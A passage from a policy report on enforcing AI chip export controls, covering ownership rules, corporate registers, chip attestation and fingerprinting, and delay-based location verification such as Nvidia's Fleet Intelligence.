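If B buys one more percentage point of the holding company, that company reaches 50% and becomes restricted. Its whole stake in Northlight then counts, which raises the total from 49% to 100%. A seller would have to know B's exact shareholding in Singapore to decide whether it could ship servers to Lisbon.

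A's direct stake should still worry a careful exporter, and Northlight might need a licence for another reason if its ultimate parent were Chinese. A fixed percentage is useful because an exporter can calculate a buyer's ownership from documents, whereas control can rest on a private conversation. But anyone planning to evade the rule also knows what percentage to stay below.

### The parent-company rule and the disputed gap

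For advanced chips, the parent-company rule requires a licence for any customer with a Chinese ultimate parent, blacklisted or not. In May 2026, officials and companies argued over whether this requirement had lapsed.

The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the parent-company requirement from one provision of the regulations to another, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, sellers could not be sure whether the relocated requirement still applied. Some Chinese technology companies bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

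On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were located. BIS says it has enforced the requirement since 2023. Bloomberg reported that administration officials had argued that week over whether their own policy had left a gap.

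BIS is probably right that the requirement had stayed in effect, because moving a rule does not repeal it. But sellers had good reason to be confused, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) attributes the guidance to questions from industry. BIS also said the guidance did not require data centres that had received such chips without a licence to stop using them, at least for the time being.

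Both the length of the gap and the quantity of hardware involved are uncertain. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only a little over 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance. One source told the *South China Morning Post* that the quantity was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* repeats this figure, but its headline refers to chips and its text refers to servers. Chips seem more likely, because even 200,000 servers with eight chips each would hold 1.6 million chips, more than three times the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025.

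If these purchases happened as described, better ownership checks would have done little to stop them. The subsidiaries' parents were well-known companies, and sellers could identify them and still believe they didn't need a licence. This was a fault in the rules and their enforcement, much like the one that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The November 2026 rule restated the licence requirement, so future sellers will find it harder to claim they misunderstood it.

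### What the registers hold

The parent-company rule makes sellers responsible for knowing who owns a customer, but official registers give sellers limited help. The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national register of beneficial owners. In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, which removed most of the companies the register was meant to cover.

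American banks separately collect owners' details for business accounts, but chip sellers cannot search the banks' files. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed changing how often banks must collect the details, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

The ownership of American companies has mattered more to chip controls since November 2026, when BIS exempted buyers with an American ultimate parent from its new licence requirements for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Front companies therefore have a new reason to present a Delaware shell company as a headquarters, although it is not one. Findley and colleagues found providers in Delaware, among other states, especially lax about identification.

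Since 2020, Singapore has required companies to file details of their controllers in a central register open to public agencies but not to ordinary businesses. Malaysia introduced a similar requirement in 2024 and also limited access. A seller in either country therefore has to rely on the customer or a commercial database for ownership information. In an October letter, Senator Cotton's office (2025) urged the Commerce Department to help Malaysian officials build a programme to screen the owners of the country's many new data-centre companies.

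Opening the registers would help only if somebody checked the entries. When Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022, Britain's public register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", because owners had to declare themselves but did not have to provide proof. Britain has since begun to verify people's identities, which should remove invented people from the register but not real people who hold shares for someone else.

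### Stale lists and honest customers

The think tank Atlantic Council argues in *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) that lists of forbidden names and countries will always be out of date, because companies can reorganise faster than governments can update the lists. Its evidence is a study of the commercial spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found that vendors repeatedly set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions at home. For example, when Israel's export controls hindered the vendor QuaDream, it reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.

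The Atlantic Council applies this to access to AI models, where a Chinese company can lawfully use an American service through a subsidiary in Singapore. The comparison fits chips less well, because spyware vendors moved to escape the law that governed them as sellers, while Nvidia's chips remain under American law wherever a reseller takes them. The parent-company rule also covers new subsidiaries as fully as old ones, because it doesn't rely on a list. But someone still has to discover the parent, and the spyware study is relevant there because cross-border investment also made the vendors' owners hard to trace.

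The Atlantic Council would extend ownership disclosure to every reseller in the chain and track the people behind restricted companies, since spyware founders often reappear at new firms. Tracking people would make it harder for a known smuggler to start again under a new company name, but it would do less against a first-time nominee such as Northlight's director. The Atlantic Council also suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule, which would first have to come back into force.

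The main objection to wider ownership rules is their burden on honest trade. Thomson Reuters reports BIS's estimate that suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year would avoid only about 245 licence applications. That count excludes most of the work, because exporters would also have to research many customers who turned out to need no licence. Fenwick notes that the rule was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership data. A large exporter can subscribe to a database, but a small reseller may find it cheaper to refuse any customer whose owners are hard to trace, including legitimate firms from countries with closed registers.

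Avellar and Grunewald would limit the burden by reserving the full check for high-risk cases and requiring audits only for customers who buy more than a set number of chips in a year. The threshold would spare most honest buyers an audit, but a front company could split its orders to stay below it.

For Singapore and Malaysia, the November rule shifts part of the work of checking ownership from the seller to BIS. BIS can refuse a licence until it is satisfied about the buyer's owners, and it can ask the local authorities what their registers contain. The rule does not list Portugal, so Northlight's reseller would still be the only one asking about ownership there.

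## What a chip can prove about itself: security analysis of identity and attestation

Ownership checks rely mainly on documents from the customer, who can lie. A chip can produce a signed message that its owner cannot easily forge, identifying the chip and its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it). Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do this, but Nvidia designed the feature to reassure people who rent chips, not to enforce export controls.

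### Signatures, certificates and random challenges

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the secret key.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how this works. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the published power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the message. An attacker could work out the secret 7 by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, but this becomes impractical when the number to be factored is hundreds of digits long.

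The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. The signer may need a certificate too, which creates a chain ending at a root key that the checker already trusts.

A signature from a chip proves little if the owner can alter the parts that produce it. A hardware root of trust is a component that nobody can change after manufacture, and the chip's other security checks depend on it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two parts of Nvidia's version. A key fused onto the chip establishes its identity, and secure boot lets the chip run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

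Finally, the checker has to know that a message is new. Otherwise an owner could record a valid reply, sell the chip and replay the recording for years. The checker prevents this by sending a fresh random number, which the chip must include in what it signs.

### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia does not publish a full specification of how its chips do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process on a server with eight H100 chips by intercepting messages between the software and the hardware and comparing them with Nvidia's patents and open-source code.

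During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret device identity key into fuses on each chip. Only a security processor inside the chip appears to be able to read this key. The chip combines it with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. A measurement is a hash, a short code computed from firmware or a configuration setting, and it changes if the original changes. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key.

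Five certificates, starting with Nvidia's root certificate, link the attestation key to Nvidia. Nvidia's root key signs a certificate for the chip's model, the model key signs a provisioner certificate, and the provisioner key signs the chip's identity certificate. The chip's identity key then signs the fifth certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key.

The exchange between the chip and a verifier, the program that checks it, runs as follows:

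1. The verifier collects the five certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy. It checks each signature and asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, *N*.
3. The chip returns a report, *R*, which contains *N* and the chip's measurements. It also returns a signature, *S* = Sign(*a*, *R*), where *a* is the secret attestation key.
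4. The verifier uses the public attestation key to check that *S* is a valid signature on *R*, and checks that *R* contains the same *N*.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia has signed. If they don't match, it rejects the chip.

The attestation report holds 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component. It also gives the versions of the chip's driver and start-up firmware, which the verifier uses to find the right reference files. The same steps apply to a single chip from the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

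Customers can also leave the checking to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that compares a chip's evidence with reference values and returns a signed result. A regulator who used it would rely on the company that sells the chips for the certificates, the reference values and the verdict. If the regulator ran the verifier independently, it would still rely on Nvidia for the certificates and reference values. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifying party that does not trust the manufacturer might take over firmware approval, with the manufacturer's approval keys revoked.

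An honest owner's chip can also fail attestation. According to an Nvidia advisory, the company repairs some chips of the H100's generation by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chips' measurements. With certain driver versions, the repaired chips failed attestation although nobody had tampered with them. A regulator who treated every failure as a sign of smuggling would have wrongly accused their owners.

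### What a valid reply proves

Unless someone has extracted the chip's key, a valid reply proves that a genuine Nvidia chip, running recognised firmware, answered after the verifier chose the random number. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a check's result, including the chip's model, unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. It lists no field for the chip's location, its owner or the program it is running.

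A chip in Shenzhen can therefore send a reply that is just as valid as one from a chip in Lisbon. The non-working replicas that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case could not have signed anything. But if an auditor had only sent random numbers over the internet to the warehouse holding the replicas, an accomplice could have forwarded them to the real servers in China and passed back genuine signatures. To rule this out, an auditor could connect trusted equipment directly to the machines, or time the replies to limit how far away the chips could be.

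The unique identifier can't be used to establish who owns a chip unless somebody keeps a registry that links identifiers to buyers. Even then, the registry would list Northlight as the owner of its 1,000 chips, and all of them could pass attestation every day while engineers in Shenzhen used them.

Attestation can reveal more about the workload if the user cooperates. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the main processor's protected environment and Nvidia's chips together, so the verifier also gets evidence about the software running there. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how the hardware could sign a record of the code and data loaded for a training run. An auditor with the full logs could then check them against the signatures.

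However, the same developer could run another program outside the protected environment, where nothing would record it. Such a scheme would let an honest cloud tenant prove that it ran a permitted recommender system, but not that its chips did nothing else. The detailed logs would also expose trade secrets unless software checked them automatically and disclosed only the result.

### Identity from manufacturing differences

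A stored key identifies a chip only as long as it stays secret. Another approach uses tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture and that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce on purpose. A device called a physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into a measurable response. *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2002. Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through a token containing randomly scattered particles and used the resulting speckle pattern as the token's identity. Gassend and colleagues applied the principle to silicon circuits.

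One common type uses memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and many cells settle the same way almost every time because their transistors are slightly imbalanced. The pattern across thousands of cells is different on each chip.

The pattern is not perfectly repeatable. Temperature changes, supply voltage changes and ageing can flip some of the bits, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which suggests selecting the most stable bits and using longer fingerprints. Suppose a fingerprint has 128 bits and each has a 5% chance of flipping between readings. Two readings of the same chip would differ in about six bits, while readings of two unrelated chips would differ in about 64. A verifier that accepted up to 30 differences would almost never confuse the two cases.

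A chip can use such a pattern to regenerate a secret key each time it starts, so it does not need to store the key permanently. A verifier can also compare the pattern directly with one recorded before the sale.

### The May 2026 fingerprinting study

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried the direct comparison on unmodified chips. Their program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. Slight hardware differences affect the order in which the processors reach it, and the program records that order as the fingerprint.

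A single fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. The program therefore takes a number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each processor it uses and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The verifier would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before the sale, then use each seed only once.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They measured the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between their entries:

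*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*xₙ* − *yₙ*|

For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. The program assigned each check to the chip with the closest registered fingerprint.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

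If the single-run error rate held for Northlight's 1,000 chips, the program would misidentify about 12 of them. Even for paired runs, the interval allows for up to 15 errors. The interval may be too narrow, because the 480 runs came from only 24 chips and repeated runs on one chip are not independent evidence about others. Tee and Happel expect that distinguishing more chips would take more fingerprints from each.

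A regulator's task would often be easier than picking one chip out of many, because the owner would say which chip was being tested and the verifier would need only that chip's record. But the study does not report how often a fixed cut-off would reject the right chip or accept the wrong one, and some repeated runs on the same chip differed considerably.

Tee and Happel have not shown that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use. Nor have they ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip or speed up the program. A 1% variation in the program's running time would be 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel thousands of kilometres and back. They suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and holding some in reserve, so that an attacker could never be sure of having defeated them all.

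Registration would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the study, the manufacturer would have to spend about 100 minutes measuring each chip before selling it.

A different kind of fingerprint provides some evidence of stability over a longer period. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processor inside a GPU took to read from different parts of memory. During six hours at full load, the pattern on one consumer chip barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.9997 between each snapshot and the first.

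The method also distinguished two chips perfectly, but they were different products with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not show the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. It could reveal that someone had substituted an old V100 for an H200, but a smuggler who needs a decoy might use another H200.

### Serial numbers, keys and fingerprints compared

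| Identity | How hard it is to copy | Works on a switched-off chip |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Easy, because anyone can print another label | Yes |
| Stored key | Hard without physical access, but a stolen copy works perfectly | No |
| Fingerprint measured by software | Probably hard, but nobody has tested it thoroughly | No |

Inspectors often encounter chips that are switched off, such as those in servers boxed in a warehouse. The printed serial number is the only identity in the table that they can read without turning a machine on, but it is also the only one that is easy to copy onto a replica. To check for replicas, an inspector could choose a few boxes at random, power up the servers and ask the chips to sign a random number.

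An optical token like the one from 2002 could in principle combine the advantages, because it needs no power of its own and is very hard to duplicate. But it identifies only itself, not the chip, so somebody would have to attach it in a way that left visible damage if it were moved to another chip.

### When the owner is the attacker

Gu and colleagues describe a system meant to protect a tenant's data from the data centre's operator. They assume that the operator may control the server's software and intercept traffic between its components, but they exclude sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. An export regulator cannot exclude them so easily, because a smuggler who owns the chip can spend months attacking it in private. Attackers with physical access have defeated some attestation schemes. A stolen key would be especially useful to a smuggler, because a decoy device in Lisbon could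 use it to pass checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen.

Tamper-resistant enclosures are one defence. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has tampered with it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure that wipes the chip's signing key when it detects an intrusion and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

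*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an intermediate design that puts a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall and derives the secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Breaking the wall changes the mesh, which destroys the key. The design needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

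Companies already sell small security modules with enclosures of this kind. When *Technical Options* appeared in 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though attackers had defeated an older IBM model. It was unclear whether the newer devices would withstand an attack by a government.

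AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that an enclosure must let the heat out without leaving a way in. One method it mentions is to broadcast radio waves inside the enclosure and monitor changes in how they reflect.

Ansari draws an analogy with nuclear inspections to argue that regulators should aim for tamper-evident hardware instead of waiting for tamper-proof hardware. This seems sensible for export controls, where an attacker gains little by compromising a handful of chips. If somebody had tampered with 100 of Northlight's 1,000 chips, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten were compromised, the chance would fall to about 26%, but the buyer would have gained much less.

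However, tamper evidence works only if someone checks for it. If someone in Shenzhen secretly opens an enclosure, inspectors won't find out until they visit or ask to see it.

Revoking a key limits the damage after a theft. If responses signed with the same key come from two places, or an inspector finds a broken seal, Nvidia can revoke the chip's certificate, and every verifier that checks its status will then reject it. But the chip can still run computations after revocation, so a company in Shenzhen that never planned to prove anything about its chips would lose nothing.

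Revocation would matter more if the chip could not run without its key. A manufacturer could encrypt essential firmware so that only an intact chip could unlock it, but *Technical Options* warns that one rogue employee could leak an unencrypted copy that would work on every chip.

Open designs address the risk that the security hardware contains a mistake or a hidden weakness. Gu and colleagues could not be certain which of two processors inside the H100 performs attestation, because Nvidia's public descriptions differ. They also scanned all the control registers that the host can address and found that 1,042 still returned values in protected mode. They could not tell whether this was dangerous, because most of the registers are not publicly documented. The weaknesses they reported to Nvidia concern data leaking between the main processor and the GPU, not forged attestation reports.

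A manufacturer could publish the design of a small security processor without revealing how the rest of the chip works. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the design, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips to check whether the circuits match it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure on-chip signing could take one to three years and tamper-evident chips one to five. It notes that many AI chips can already sign messages, but their resistance to attack is unclear and regulators may need new chips. Fixing a serious flaw could also mean replacing hardware. Ansari points out that if somebody breaks a cryptographic method built into a chip, a software update may not be able to replace it.

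### The unsolved problem of the whole cluster

Large AI models need thousands of chips working together, but Gu and colleagues describe a procedure that checks one chip at a time. Their test server had eight H100s and could use the protected mode with only one. Nvidia later added support for several, but left the links between them unencrypted for performance reasons, so someone with access to those links might read or alter the data passing between chips.

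Blackwell chips have largely closed that gap within a single server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran eight B200s together in protected mode with encrypted links. Running a finished model was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, and training was 10% to 13% slower. They did not test data transfers between servers or measure how long attestation takes. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending protection to a whole rack with the company's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72.

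A training cluster can fill many racks, so attesting it would still mean combining many separate reports. A thousand valid reports from Northlight would prove that a thousand genuine chips had responded, but would not show whether those chips were training one model together or running unrelated jobs, or whether another thousand chips nearby had not responded. This matters for enforcing the November 2026 rule's threshold for linked data centres.

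Nvidia's attestation toolkit can check the switches that connect its chips as well as the chips themselves, and a chip's results can optionally list its connections to those switches. A verifier could use this information to map which chips share a server or rack, but the map would include only the equipment that the operator had submitted for checking.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link through which traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world must pass, instead of attesting each chip. This is meant to let an operator prove that it has run no undeclared workloads on a cluster, even if the verifier does not trust the chips inside. But the operator must first declare the cluster and let the verifier monitor its link. A company that has hidden its servers will do neither, so a regulator still has to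 find out where the chips are.

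## Finding where a chip is: prototypes and simulations

A signed reply shows which chip answered, and the time the reply took shows roughly how far away the chip could be. Researchers have tested this idea on rented AI servers and in simulations, and Nvidia uses it in software that it now requires some customers to run.

### Why satellite positioning suits data centres badly

Satellite positioning, which can locate a phone to within a few metres, is harder to use for an AI chip because the chip usually runs in a metal rack inside a large building. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that satellite signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls. Radio interference from the equipment makes reception worse, and a receiver would take up scarce space on the chip.

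The owner can also fake the signal, because civilian GPS is unencrypted. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a test in which researchers used false signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Another team built its spoofing equipment for about $200. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that data centres near sensitive borders could install antennas for authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, but only as a supplement to other checks.

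### Turning a delay into a distance

Delay-based location verification does not rely on the chip to know where it is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

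Here *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* is the signal speed and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. A verifier who wants a distance limit that nobody can evade would have to assume that speed, and the same 10-millisecond reply would then show that the chip is within 1,500 km. IAPS expects that this stricter calculation would often fail to verify chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time, because real internet connections are much slower than light.

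A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. Shenzhen is about 11,000 km from Lisbon, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 110 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Lisbon over fibre. If Northlight's chips answer in 5 milliseconds, they are not in Shenzhen. If they take 150 milliseconds, they could be in Shenzhen or in Lisbon on a congested connection.

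Delays like this are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives average round-trip times of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A reply that takes 356 milliseconds could have come from up to 35,600 km away. That rules out nowhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

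An owner can also slow a reply on purpose. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit, and if a reply takes longer, the chip's location remains unverified. Congestion only adds time, so the fastest of several replies is the most informative. The unsigned design note proposes sending about 20 pings in a row and keeping the fastest, then flagging a chip only if suspicious results continue for hours or days.

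### Narrowing the area with several landmarks

One landmark places a chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. If landmarks in Porto and Seville each get a reply from Northlight's chips in 4 milliseconds, the chips must be within 400 km of both cities. That puts them where the two circles overlap, an area covering central Portugal and part of western Spain.

Export enforcement often needs less precision than this, because the regulator only has to rule out barred countries. A landmark in Lisbon is more than 6,500 km from the nearest part of China, so a reply within 65 milliseconds rules out China. A landmark in Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so it would need a reply in less than 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. IAPS expects that several landmarks would be enough for all of Africa or South America, but that each major city or subregion in East Asia might need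 its own.

In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) built a working location service based on internet delays and tested it mainly in the United States. It located computers to within 100 km across much of the test area. According to the design note, this took 450 landmarks, and a separate European study reached similar accuracy with 80. Both studies located ordinary computers, whose owners mostly had no reason to hide them.

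### Tests on real AI servers

Somebody has already built a prototype for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that it used servers rented from Google as landmarks. The prototype is evidence that the method can work with an existing chip and ordinary cloud servers, but neither source gives accuracy figures.

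Alpay and Alpay published measurements in June 2026 from several rented machines. In the first test, a machine that was supposedly in Sofia timed its connections to 30 landmarks. The smallest circle these timings produced had a radius of 3,168 km, so the method could place the machine only on roughly the right continent. Alpay and Alpay report that the method rejected 9 of 11 false locations, but their table lists only ten, with nine rejected and Reykjavik accepted.

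Alpay and Alpay got much better results by timing the machines' replies from outside, using a worldwide network of measurement devices called RIPE Atlas. For a server with a B200 chip, 169 devices responded. One reported a reply too fast to be possible from its registered location, so they discarded it. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the server is at most 79 km from that device.

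The test located a V100 server, which had fewer measurement devices nearby, to within 270 km of its claimed site. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund describes verification as checking that a chip stays within a 50-mile (about 80 km) radius. Only the B200 result was precise enough to meet that standard.

These tests were easier than real enforcement would be. The closest rejected city in the first test's table, New York, was more than 3,000 km outside the area the measurements allowed. A regulator would more often need to tell Malaysia from southern China. In the B200 test, the devices also timed replies from a network port on the server rather than signed replies from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay measured the GPU's fingerprint separately, so their timings show where the server was but don't prove that a particular chip was inside it.

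### Why variation in honest replies sets the accuracy

A constant delay does no harm, because the verifier can measure it once and subtract it. A variable delay is harder to deal with. If honest replies take anywhere from 3 to 13 milliseconds, the verifier has to accept replies of up to 13 milliseconds or it will reject honest chips. But a chip that could have answered in 3 milliseconds then has 10 milliseconds to spare, enough for its signals to travel an extra 1,000 km each way. The verifier cannot tell whether a slow reply came from a busy network or from farther away.

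In November 2026, *5G CATS*, from Texas A&M University, simulated a way to reduce this variation. Its design would put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, and a licensed phone company or similar operator would run a private base station at each approved site. The reply would then bypass the server's software and network equipment, which add unpredictable delays.

Ordinary 5G would not be good enough, because a device in the simulated version could send data only about once every 10 milliseconds, and that wait could hide the extra travel time of a reply from 1,000 km away. *5G CATS* instead uses a low-delay 5G service that lets a device send every 1.25 milliseconds. The paper simulated 20 cells of each kind, with 1,000 checks per cell, and set the time limit to accept 99.9% of honest replies.

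| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | *5G CATS* |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Spread between them | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Extra distance the spread could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which it rejected every relayed reply | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The hidden distance comes from the same formula, with the spread in place of the round-trip time: 200 × 2.60 / 2 = 260 km. In *5G CATS*, the verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed from 150 km and 99% of those from 250 km. Adding 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the phone network raised the time limit to 15.95 milliseconds but left the spread almost unchanged, at 2.62 milliseconds. Distance to the verifier therefore mattered much less than the consistency of the connection.

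All of these figures come from simulations, and nobody has built such a chip. Each simulated cell served one chip, 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real data centre might have thousands of chips sharing a cell. But the simulator lacked two features that should make replies faster, so a real system could do better or worse.

Someone could set up a false base station that imitates an approved one. To detect this, the verifier would compare the chip's report of its base station with the phone company's own records. The researchers specified this important check but did not simulate it.

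### Relayed replies and compromised landmarks

An owner might have another machine relay a chip's replies, or someone might take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements. IAPS cites a study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved a computer's apparent position by about 700 km.

Relaying adds delay, so the main defence is to place landmarks close to the approved site and set a tight time limit. The chip should also be able to check that it is talking to a genuine landmark, as a security engineer at the chip company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Keeping landmarks out of barred countries makes them harder to tamper with. With enough landmarks, the verifier can discard measurements that disagree with the rest. Sheng and colleagues designed their service to tolerate some dishonest participants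 in this way.

A registry of chips' approved locations would help too. A smuggler would then have to make a chip registered in Lisbon appear to be near Lisbon, not just somewhere outside China.

IAPS still thinks a well-resourced government could sometimes defeat the method. It compares delay-based checks to an email spam filter, which is useful because it stops most low-effort attempts. The comparison fits small smugglers, but a few sophisticated ones might account for most of the chips. In Epoch AI's list of reported chip diversions, two cases made up about nine-tenths of the computing power.

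### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location verification technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. At first it was an optional feature of software for managing large numbers of GPUs. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, Nvidia called this a "customer-installed software agent" that monitors the health, integrity and inventory of a customer's chips. It would support Blackwell chips first because they have stronger security features.

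Nvidia's software reports how operators are using and configuring their GPUs, along with any errors. It estimates a GPU's location from the network delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says this is about as accurate as locating a device by its IP address. That is probably enough to identify the country in most cases, but less useful near a border.

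On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia began requiring "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits.

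EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Somala and Bye's estimates imply that Nvidia will produce about six million AI chips in 2026 alone, so the tool probably covers only a small share of the chips in use.

The operator's consent matters because the software runs on the operator's own machines, and *5G CATS* points out that an operator can disable or remove it. Some of the data may also be unreliable. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that whoever controls a server can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on its GPUs. A signed identity is much harder to forge, but the operator can still stop the chip from replying.

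Nvidia can put pressure on operators that refuse to run its monitoring software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A company that wants more chips so has reason to keep the software running, and Nvidia can investigate if 2,000 of its GPUs suddenly stop reporting. But a front company that has already bought all the chips it wants has little to lose by switching the software off.

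### Reporting a location or disabling a chip

Fleet Intelligence reports where a chip is and leaves the response to people. Geofencing goes further by disabling a chip, or reducing its performance, when it is outside an approved area. Printer companies similarly sell cartridges that work only in certain regions.

Location reporting can reveal very little about a chip's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a secure device could time its own connection to a landmark without identifying itself, then report only that it was in an allowed area. The weakness of reporting is that somebody has to act on it. If a chip reports from Shenzhen, BIS learns that the controls have failed but cannot easily get the chip back. Geofencing could stop the chip from working without an inspector visiting it.

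Disabling chips also creates new risks. Burga of the Institute for Progress tells Semiconductor Engineering that verification adds little for an attacker to exploit, whereas whoever controls a remote shutdown system, or outsiders who break into it, could misuse it. Errors also do more harm, because a false shutdown can interrupt an honest company's work, while a false report may lead to an email or an inspection.

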